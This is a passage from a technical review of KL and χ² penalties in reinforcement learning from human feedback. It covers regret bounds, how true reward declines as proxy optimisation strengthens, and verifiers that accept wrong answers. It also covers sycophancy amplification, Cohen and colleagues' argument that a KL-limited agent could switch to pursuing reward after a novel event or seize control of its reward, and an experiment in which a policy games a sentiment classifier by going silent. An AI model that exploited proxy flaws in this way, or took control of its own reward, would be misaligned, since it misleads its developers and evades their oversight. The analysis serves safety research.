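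The same argument with a KL penalty requires bounding the reference average of exp(Δ/β) instead of σ, and a rare overestimate can make that average enormous. Suppose the learner gives a reward of 1 to a flawed kind of response whose true reward is 0, and correctly gives 0.5 to everything else. If the flawed kind makes up 0.01% of the reference policy's responses, σ is 0.01. With a KL penalty and β = 0.05, the optimal policy produces flawed responses 69% of the time. With the χ² penalty, it produces them 0.11% of the time at the same β, and only 2.5% even at β = 0.002. Raising the KL coefficient to about 0.11 would hold the flawed responses to 1%, but the coefficient needed depends on how rare and how large the error is, which the developer usually doesn't know.

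The difference comes from the shape of the two optima. Under the KL penalty, the density ratio w between the new and the reference probability grows exponentially with the reward. Under the χ² penalty, it grows in a straight line:

w(a) = 1 + ( r̂(a) − λ ) / β

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and w is zero wherever the formula is negative. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely, compared with about 22,000 times under KL.

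Huang, Zhan and colleagues build this into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the fact that, under a KL penalty, the reward equals β · log w plus a constant for each prompt. It therefore treats β · log w as the model's implied reward, and adjusts the model until preferred responses tend to have higher implied rewards than rejected ones. The χ² version combines both penalties, which changes the implied reward to

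β · ( w + log w )

The rest of the method is almost the same. Keeping the logarithm ensures that every response retains some probability, so each reward difference still corresponds to a definite pair of ratios. The added w penalizes large ratios more heavily. If β = 0.1 and the model leaves one response at its reference probability, DPO would make a response whose reward is higher by 1 22,000 times as likely as under the reference, while the χ² version would make it about 9 times as likely.

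Zhao and colleagues find a related advantage for the χ² divergence, and others with similar curvature, when they judge each policy on its own regularised objective. The plug-in estimator then reaches the 1/ε rate without pessimism or a coverage factor. A small change Δ in the estimated reward of an action changes its probability by about π_ref(a) · Δ/β, so the loss depends on the average of Δ² under the reference policy, which the data come from. In simulated bandits and a test on handwritten digits, the loss under a KL penalty depended on how well the reference policy covered the good actions. Under the χ² penalty, this dependence was small or disappeared quickly as the data grew.

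The bound has no coverage factor because it compares the learner with the optimum under the χ² penalty, which stays close to the reference. A guarantee on return relative to a distant policy still depends on C*, as in the bound of 2σ√C* above. The missing factor therefore does not mean that the learner can find a good policy in poor data.

### What a fast rate implies for the return

Any bound on regularised regret converts into a bound on plain regret. Take a comparison policy whose KL divergence from the reference is D_c, measured along its whole path if there are several steps. The learned policy's penalised value is within ε of the optimum's, so it is also at most ε below the comparison policy's. Adding back the comparison policy's penalty, and ignoring the learned policy's own, gives

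plain regret ≤ ε + β · D_c

Suppose the comparison policy always gives a kind of response that the reference gives 1% of the time, so D_c is 4.6 nats. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the bound on plain regret is 0.461. The second term contributes 0.46 of this, and more data would reduce only the remaining 0.001.

Reducing β shrinks the second term, but the fast rate then disappears. For a plain regret of 0.02, a developer could aim for ε = 0.01 and set β to 0.01/4.6, or about 0.002. β is then smaller than ε, so the amount of data in the bandit formula is KC*/ε² again. The same happens for any comparison policy at least 1 nat from the reference, if the bound splits the regret evenly between the two terms. The KL penalty changes the target to a policy that is easier to learn, so it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed from 1/ε² to 1/ε for someone who cares about the return.

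Over long horizons, the best-understood settings of β leave the least room to improve on the reference policy. At β = 1.4H, where Liu's H³ rate begins to apply, the optimum gives no action more than about twice its reference probability in any state. With H = 100, β is 140, so the conversion to a bound on plain regret adds 140 for every nat of D_c. If the comparison policy is more than 0.71 nats from the reference, that bound exceeds 100, the highest possible return.

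A learner can do better on the return while doing worse on the regularised objective. In Liu's task with the rare actions, raising β from 0.4 to 20 cuts the plug-in estimator's regularised regret from about 5.4 to about 0.8 in a large dataset, while the reference policy's is only 0.14. Yet the plug-in policy's return is 12.4, compared with 11.9 for the reference and 12.2 for the regularised optimum. The plug-in policy scores badly on the regularised objective largely because it shifts probability among rare actions that are equally good, which adds to the KL penalty without changing the reward.

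Before relying on a fast rate, a developer can check the reference policy's own regularised regret. In Liu's simulation with β = 8H and four million samples, the explicit bound behind the H³ rate was at least 34,000 times the regularised regret of keeping the reference policy. The rate describes how the loss shrinks as data grow, but at that sample size the bound does not show that learning improved on the reference policy.

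All these rates also assume that the learner can represent the true reward and that its data are correct on average. Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume that their function class contains the true reward or payoff, and the other papers assume that each recorded reward is correct or has the correct mean. If the labels come from a misspecified proxy, a fast rate means the learner approaches the proxy's regularised optimum sooner.

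The first formula in this section gives a rough estimate of the regret that remains however much data the learner has. If the proxy's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 over the actions that π* chooses, and β is 0.5, the regularised regret on the true reward levels off at about 0.01. A smaller β raises that level.

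## What happens to true reward as the penalty is weakened

A KL penalty usually delays the divergence between proxy and true reward rather than preventing it. As the penalty weight β falls towards zero, the regularised optimum puts more probability on the responses with the highest proxy reward. If the number of possible responses is finite, it ends up choosing only among those. Its final true reward then depends on the true reward of those responses, and the reference policy affects only how small β must be before the policy reaches that limit. True reward may rise at first, so a developer who loosens the penalty in steps can see real improvement before the decline begins.

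### When true reward starts to fall

Write η = 1/β, so that loosening the penalty means raising η. In a one-step problem, the regularised optimum is then proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(η · r̂(a)). As η rises, the logarithm of each response's probability changes at a rate equal to its proxy reward minus the policy's current average proxy reward. Responses that score above the average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Multiplying each response's true reward by the change in its probability, and adding up, gives

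d/dη E_η[r] = E_η[ r · (r̂ − E_η[r̂]) ] = Cov_η(r, r̂)

where E_η and Cov_η are the average and the covariance under the current policy. True reward therefore rises exactly while true and proxy reward are positively correlated under the current policy. Bakshi and Bose prove this identity for planners that weight candidate plans in the same exponential way.

Putting r̂ in place of r shows that the proxy rises at a rate equal to its own variance, which is never negative. The KL divergence from the reference grows at the rate η · Var_η(r̂). Dividing one rate by another gives

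- true reward gained per unit of proxy reward: Cov_η(r, r̂) / Var_η(r̂)
- true reward gained per nat of KL: β · Cov_η(r, r̂) / Var_η(r̂)

The first ratio is the slope of the line that best predicts true reward from proxy reward across the current policy's responses. Since r = r̂ − e, the slope becomes negative when the reward error e rises by more than one unit on average for each unit of proxy reward.

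Close to the reference policy, the gain in true reward is about √2 · ρ · σ_r · √KL, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards and σ_r is the standard deviation of the true reward, both under the reference policy. This is why researchers usually plot true reward against the square root of the KL divergence.

With many prompts, the rate is the average of the within-prompt covariances. Scores that separate easy prompts from hard ones but do not rank responses to the same prompt contribute nothing. The identity also holds for tasks with deterministic transitions and a fixed number of steps, if each whole path is treated as one response. It fails in this simple form when transitions are random.

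### A proxy that looks accurate until the policy moves

Suppose a policy can give three kinds of response, which the reference policy gives with probabilities 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −5. The proxy reward equals the true reward for the first two kinds, which make up 99.9% of the reference policy's responses.

| β | Share of the third response | Proxy reward | True reward | Correlation | KL (nats) |
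|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.102 | 0.094 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 1.18 | 1.1% | 0.236 | 0.146 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.277 | 0.142 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.78 | 3.6% | 0.382 | 0.094 | −0.42 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 19.8% | 0.954 | −0.63 | −0.82 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 99.5% | 2.99 | −4.97 | −0.99 | 6.85 |

True reward peaks at β ≈ 1.18, where the correlation passes through zero. At β = 1, the policy is past the peak but still better than the reference. Below β ≈ 0.78 it is worse than the reference, and as β goes to zero its true reward tends to −5. The proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so the training curve doesn't show the decline in true reward.

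Checking the proxy on the reference policy's responses would probably not help either. A sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing none of the third kind, and the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly on such a sample.

Making the flaw rarer postpones the decline. If the third response's reference probability is cut to one in a million and the second response receives the difference, true reward peaks at 0.74, at β ≈ 0.27. The policy improves far more before true reward starts to fall, but true reward still approaches −5 as β approaches 0.

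In some cases true reward never improves. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a language model with one good output, worth 0, and a set of bad outputs, each worth −1. An automated judge scores the good output correctly but gives every bad one a positive score γ. If γ = 1 and the original model produces a bad output 0.1% of the time, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. But the correlation between the judge's score and true reward is −1, because the judge scores every bad output above the good one. True reward falls as soon as training begins, and half of all outputs are bad at β ≈ 0.14. A low average error therefore does not show that true reward will rise, even at first.

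True reward can also change direction more than once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), however, gives conditions under which it changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. The paper studies best-of-n sampling and some related methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. True reward may rise and then fall, which the paper calls reward hacking, or fall and then rise, which it calls reward grokking.

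As the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy's true reward has a single peak if the average true reward of responses with a given proxy score rises with the score up to some point and then falls. The three-response case satisfies this condition. If the proxy is flawed in several separate ranges of scores, true reward may peak more than once, and the first peak a developer finds may not be the highest.

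### Independent errors with light tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the strongest positive result. It proves that the true reward of the regularised optimum grows without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero, assuming that the true reward r and the reward error e are independent under the reference policy, that both have light tails, and that r has no upper limit.

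The factor exp(r̂/β) splits into exp(r/β) · exp(e/β), so r and e remain independent at every β. Cov(r, r + e) therefore equals Var(r), which is positive, so by the covariance identity true reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens. The policy's distribution of true reward is the same as if training had used the true reward with the same β.

If r and e are both normal with standard deviation 1, the optimum's true reward exceeds the reference's by 1/β and its proxy reward by 2/β, so half of the proxy gain is real at every β. The KL divergence is 1/β², which makes the true gain √KL. A perfect proxy would give a true gain of √(2 · KL) at the same KL, so the error reduces the gain but never reverses it.

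The limit makes sense only if the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference is finite for every β. This holds when the reward has normal tails. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a reward above t falls as exp(−t/s), the average is infinite once β drops to s, and the penalised problem has no optimum for β below s.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, so very large values are rare but not negligible. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean under the reference policy, then for any target and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, some policy stays within the limit and has an average proxy reward above the target. This theorem doesn't require independence.

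Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is t^−2 for t above 1. The reference policy then produces an error above one million about once in a trillion responses. A policy that does so 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a KL divergence of

0.001 · log(0.001/10^−12) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats

Giving a probability of one in 1,000 to errors above one million adds at least 1,000 to the average proxy reward. Giving a probability of one in 100,000 to errors above one billion adds at least 10,000 and requires a smaller KL, about 0.0003 nats. If the error instead had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.02 nats could raise its average by no more than 0.2.

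These policies gain almost nothing in true reward. If the true reward has a light tail, the possible change in its average shrinks to zero as the KL does. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof covers text generation when the reward depends only on the finished response.

When r̂ has a heavy tail, the average of exp(r̂/β) is infinite however large β is, so the penalised objective has no maximum. The theorem shows that bad policies with excellent scores exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both r̂ and the KL grow without limit during training, which could allow true reward to grow as well.

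A fixed KL budget may not preserve gains in true reward. A policy can raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay within the budget by exploiting less often or by giving up some of the quality of its ordinary responses. Once the exploits supply most of the proxy reward, that loss of quality has less effect on the total. This suggests that true reward will end up close to that of the reference policy, though the argument comes from a toy model and is not a theorem.

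Any real reward model has a maximum output because it accepts a finite number of inputs, but a very high maximum can still behave like a heavy tail. If the proxy in the example has a maximum of one million, an optimum exists for every β. However, the one-in-a-trillion responses at that maximum make up about one in a million of the policy's outputs at β ≈ 72,000 and half of them at β ≈ 36,000. A developer who halved the penalty from the first value to the second would see almost no warning before the collapse.

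Clipping the reward to a narrow range removes the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it can introduce a new error when the true reward is also heavy-tailed. For example, an automated trader whose reward ignores everything beyond a moderate profit or loss has no more incentive to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one.

A different divergence can also help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which depends on a power α of the density ratio w:

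(1/(α − 1)) · log E_ref[w^α], with α above 1

At α = 2, the Rényi divergence equals log(1 + χ²). The policy change with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a Rényi divergence of about 13.8 nats at this order, because it makes some responses a billion times as likely. For errors whose tails shrink as exp(−t^θ), where θ below 1 means a heavy tail, Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the proxy reward can rise. The cap doesn't guarantee that true reward rises. In their experiments, which included searches for token sequences that exploit the reward model, the higher-order penalties kept the proxy and true rewards closer together than KL did.

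### Errors that depend on quality

The positive result depends more on independence than on light tails. In the three-response example, rewards lie between −5 and 3, so they have no heavy tail, yet true reward still collapses.

It is also not enough for the proxy to be right on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. At every level of true reward, the error averages zero and has a light tail. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so true reward stays below 1 however small β becomes. If the error were independent of true reward, true reward would grow without limit as β shrinks.

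If the true reward and the error have a joint normal distribution, dependence matters only through one number. Under the KL penalty, the covariance between true and proxy reward is then the same at every β and equals

Var(r) + Cov(r, e)

As the penalty is weakened, true reward keeps rising if this is positive and falls from the start if it is negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves a related result for optimisation that keeps only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold. When the true reward varies more than the error, the average true reward of the remaining responses grows without limit.

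Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that the correlation between proxy and true reward among the remaining top-scoring responses goes to zero, a combination they call benign. This is consistent with the covariance identity, which uses the correlation over all the responses the penalised policy produces. A developer who sees a weak correlation after checking only the top-scoring responses may therefore conclude too early that optimisation has stopped helping.

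Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true reward, and its tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, raising the threshold on their sum brings the true reward back to its original average. A very large sum is then almost always due to the error, and the true reward is no better than in an ordinary response. If the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the true reward, optimisation can lower the true reward instead of leaving it unchanged. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already distinguished these two outcomes and shown that the tail of the error determines which one occurs.

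Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where large errors coincide with low true reward. The true reward has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. When the error has a t^−2 tail, responses with a proxy reward above 100 have an average true reward of about 0.0001. In this family, a lighter power-law tail makes true reward fall faster, because a given large error then implies an even lower true reward. The heaviness of the tail alone therefore doesn't determine how much harm optimisation will do.

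### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's rewards looked roughly normal, while the evidence for Starling was ambiguous. They then used Llama 7B-chat to generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, and Starling's rewards for these looked roughly normal. This second test is more relevant because the sequences came from a plausible reference policy.

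Random samples contain few extreme values, so the team also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The sequences they found were too improbable, and their rewards too low, to resemble the heavy-tailed construction. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

These results make catastrophic Goodhart less likely for those two models under that reference policy. They are weaker evidence about rare flaws. A kind of response that occurs once in a million samples has a 98% chance of being absent from 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light-tailed proxy also suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed. Above all, measuring the spread of the proxy does not show whether its errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues say that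 independence seems to fail in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

The best-known measurements of the decline come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

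With d for √KL, and positive constants a and b that depend on the proxy and the method, the gold reward followed

- best-of-n sampling: R = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero, the level of the initial policy, at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The second, for reinforcement learning, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL. The second formula can't be right for very small distances, since its slope at zero is infinite.

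Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted new results well for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines. More training data also helped, but they found no simple formula for its effect, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

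Gao and colleagues trained policies with several KL penalty strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping training earlier would have. At a given KL, the penalty produced a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward.

This fits the theory, in which the regularised optimum has the highest proxy reward, but not necessarily the highest true reward, of any policy with the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may depend strongly on their training settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how fast the policy can change, even without an explicit KL penalty.

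Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach a given gold reward, and its gold reward began to decline at a higher KL. Some changes to a policy increase the KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise. A KL limit that is safe for one method may be too tight or too loose for another.

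The decline in gold reward rules out independent normal noise as the explanation for the proxy's error, because gold reward would then rise steadily with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues also point to dependence between error and quality, though they can't exclude a heavy-tailed error in the 2022 models. Whatever the cause, the covariance identity implies that a decline along the path of regularised optima means proxy and gold reward have become negatively correlated among the policy's own responses.

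### Later tests of the curves

True reward also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements of which answer is better in place of the gold reward. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic function of KL. A quadratic function of √KL fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support the shape of the curve more than the logarithm in it. The decline remained after adjusting for answer length. In robot planning, Bakshi and Bose likewise found that the true returns for each task lay near a single curve in √KL.

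Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address the question that Gao and colleagues left open, how the curve depends on the amount of data. They imagine a large set of responses whose true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The learner sees M comparisons between pairs of responses and may move by at most D nats from the reference. Its gain in true reward is then at most

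σ · √( 2 · min( D, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The limit involving D is the earlier change-of-measure bound, applied to the true reward instead of the error. The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. The learner can at best choose the best relevant response among those it has seen compared, and the highest of N normal variables is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Aouad and colleagues construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound, even with noisy labels.

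According to this formula, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies at most another 2.3 nats. Going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons with p = 1 raises the limit on the gain by only about a third. A developer can't use the formula to calculate an absolute budget, because p is a stylised quantity that nobody can measure directly. The formula also assumes that rewards are independent, but real reward models generalise between similar responses.

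The team tested how the highest gold reward a proxy could reach depended on the number of comparisons, M, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, and the statistical test could not distinguish it from √(log M). For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the test favoured √(log M). The evidence for very slow growth is therefore strong, but it is weaker for the exact formula.

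These experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples from the reference policy, without training a policy. Because they recorded peaks, they provide little evidence of how steeply true reward falls afterwards. The theory predicts no fall for the proxy in its proof, which is the best estimate of the true reward given the data. The expected values of this proxy and the true reward are equal for every policy, so extra KL would not improve true reward, but would not reduce it either. The declines in trained models must come from errors that this idealised proxy does not make.

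*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has a similar gap. It proves that the difference between a policy optimised on the gold reward and one optimised on a proxy depends on 1/β and on the proxy's mean squared error, which helps explain why a weak penalty causes problems. But it assumes that proxy rewards equal the gold reward on average across possible proxies, and it leaves systematic errors to future work. The result therefore doesn't cover a flaw that every retrained proxy would share, such as the overrated third response in the earlier example.

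Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that several developers have recently dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as checking the final answer to a maths problem. The penalty slows training on these tasks and may not improve the result. They warn that dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model or an automated judge.

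Their alternative penalises the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward. In one run, a small language model learned to solve maths problems under a judge that had the correct answers, and its true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse. Across their experiments, it did better than a KL penalty with both learned reward models and automated judges.

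The theory behind this penalty assumes continuous actions, but a language model chooses among discrete tokens. The theory also covers only errors that create sharp peaks. If the proxy overrates a broad range of similar responses by about the same amount, the gradient there can be small, and Ackermann and colleagues do not show that their penalty keeps the policy away from those responses.

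## When the reference policy itself allows the failure

Staying near a reference policy prevents a harmful behaviour only if the reference rarely shows it. For example, under the verifier bound from Moya and colleagues, a small KL divergence guarantees few accepted wrong answers only if the reference also gives few of them.

### What the penalty keeps from the reference

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. For each prompt, the KL-regularised optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), before rescaling. Among accepted answers, the ratio of wrong to correct therefore stays the same as under the reference policy, however small β becomes.

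If the reference answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time and gives an accepted wrong answer 2% of the time, their shares of the optimized policy's answers approach 83% and 17% as β goes to zero. If the reference is correct only 0.1% of the time, the same 2% grows to 95%. A failure rate that looks tolerable on average can therefore produce mostly wrong answers on the prompts where the reference is least often correct.

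Verifiers that accept some wrong answers are one case of the effect the covariance identity describes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to sycophancy, where language models flatter or agree with their users. If the reference policy's high-scoring responses are more sycophantic than its other responses, stronger optimisation increases sycophancy.

The penalty can also preserve faults to which the reward correctly gives a low score. Suppose the reference gives a bad response 1% of the time, and the reward is 0 for bad responses and 1 for all others. With β = 0.5, the policy that maximises the penalised return still gives a bad response 0.14% of the time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that any policy with fewer bad outputs than this optimum must have a lower penalised return.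 *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that an ordinary KL penalty towards an imperfect reference lowers the best achievable rate of correct answers. It proposes constraining only the relative probabilities of the correct responses, which requires knowing which responses are correct.

Training can do worse than the regularised optimum because it needn't preserve the ratio of wrong to correct answers. Moya and colleagues study exact gradient training on a verifier's reward, without a KL penalty. In their simplest example, the verifier accepts one correct answer and one wrong answer, and rejects a third. Whichever accepted answer is more common at the start becomes more common relative to the other.

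In the simulated bandits, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When the initial share was 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when it was 50%, correctness fell from the beginning.

They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The model had first learned from a mixture of answers, of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but would pass the verifier, and 40% would fail it. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4% of the model's test answers passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct.

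A penalty that uses only the policy, the reference and the verifier cannot guarantee a fix, however well it is designed. Moya and colleagues imagine swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the accepted answers. The training record would be identical, and so would the updates, but an update that reduces wrong answers under one labelling would reduce correct answers under the other. Telling the two labellings apart requires information from another source. When the team checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training updates, the digit model reached 95.2% correctness.

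### One departure in a long run

The KL divergence from adopting a rare behaviour can look negligible when averaged over a long run. Suppose the reference policy gives a behaviour a probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million. A policy that always shows the behaviour, and otherwise follows the reference, has a KL divergence of 20 · log 2 = 13.9 nats. Over 10,000 steps, that averages 0.0014 nats per step. Even a limit of 0.01 nats per step allows 100 nats over the run, about seven times what the behaviour requires.

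The policy incurs this KL penalty only once if the reference tends to continue the behaviour after it starts. Language models often do this because they predict text that fits what came before. A behaviour that goes against the reference's predictions at every step would incur a much larger total penalty.

A fixed penalty coefficient has the same weakness. Suppose the behaviour earns an extra 0.01 of proxy reward per step, with no discounting and no randomness in the environment. With β = 1, the optimal regularised policy shows the behaviour in about 2.6 of every million 100-step runs. In 10,000-step runs, it shows the behaviour almost every time, because the extra reward adds up to 100 while the one-time KL penalty is still 13.9 nats.

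Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, give evidence that a few departures from the base model can redirect a whole response. They compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. Training had raised accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write responses, substituting the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain and nearly doubled the length of the responses. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The experiment concerns improved reasoning rather than harm, and most of the gain needed later substitutions as well as the opening.

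### A reference that only predicts a trusted policy

In the cases so far, the reference policy sometimes showed the behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL constraint can fail even when the people the reference imitates would never act harmfully. A language model's reference policy is usually a network trained to predict what people write, so it only approximates those people.

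Training a predictor makes KL(trusted, predictor) small, and the penalty makes KL(new policy, predictor) small. Neither limits KL(new policy, trusted). If the trusted policy never takes some action and the predictor gives it a probability of 0.1%, KL(trusted, predictor) is only 0.001 nats. A new policy that copies the predictor exactly incurs no penalty, but KL(new policy, trusted) is infinite.

The gap matters most in situations that the training data don't cover. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have generated the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Their argument runs as follows:

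1. The predictor averages the predictions of all its programs, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards those that predicted the past well.
2. For every program, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event E happens, and then switches to pursuing the proxy reward. The variant is longer by at most Δ bits, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
3. If E has never happened, the original and the variant have made the same predictions, so no amount of past data has changed their relative weight.
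4. When E happens, the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The predictor therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
5. Switching to the reward-seeking policy then costs at most Δ bits of KL, or 0.69Δ nats, for the whole of the remaining run.

A policy can copy the predictor at no cost until E happens and spend its whole budget afterwards. If Δ were 20, the predictor would give the switch a probability of at least 2^−20, and the cost would be the 13.9 nats calculated above. (The theorem as published divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies by it, which gives a looser bound.)

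More data raises the KL penalty for the failure very slowly. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and it matters only because simple events gradually stop being new. However long the history, some simple event has not yet happened, such as reaching a large, round-numbered step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

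### What the theorem assumes

The extra length Δ is the sum of the lengths of the shortest programs for the reward function, the event, and a number that determines when the search for a good policy stops, plus a constant for the remaining code. The stopping number is the target value multiplied by the predictor's probability for the history so far. Its program can be short even when the history is very improbable. For a history with probability 2^−1,000,000, a power of two that takes roughly 20 to 30 bits to describe is enough to get within a factor of two of the optimal value, and about seven more bits are enough to get within 1%.

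Cohen and colleagues call the constant small but don't calculate it. Since it covers code for searching through policies, a total of several hundred bits seems more realistic than 20. At 500 bits, the switch would take at most 347 nats. A strict budget for the whole run would rule that out, but averaged over a million steps it is 0.00035 nats per step.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. The theorem also defines a policy's value using the predictor's own model of the environment. It shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget, but not that training will find it or that high-scoring policies are harmful. For the claim of harm, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that a capable agent could secure near-maximal reward by taking control of how it is rewarded. If ordinary good behaviour also earned near-maximal reward, the theorem would not be a cause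 for concern.

Changing the distance measure doesn't help by itself. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that are optimal for the proxy become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself. A finite KL limit at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference policy.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher, with Mixtral as its reference policy. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

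The team first tried a fixed penalty per token but couldn't tune it, because a weak penalty stopped mattering once the policy found a rewarding strategy and a stronger one prevented learning. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. This led the student to reply with nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget in its first few turns. After that, the reference policy predicted more silence, so staying silent added little KL divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget moving towards silence and succeeded only part of the time.

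GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total KL budget the same, empty turns became more common under the 20-nat budget and stayed about as common under the 10-nat budget. The KL per token had halved, so a developer tracking it would have wrongly concluded that the policy was closer to the reference. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track the total KL instead.

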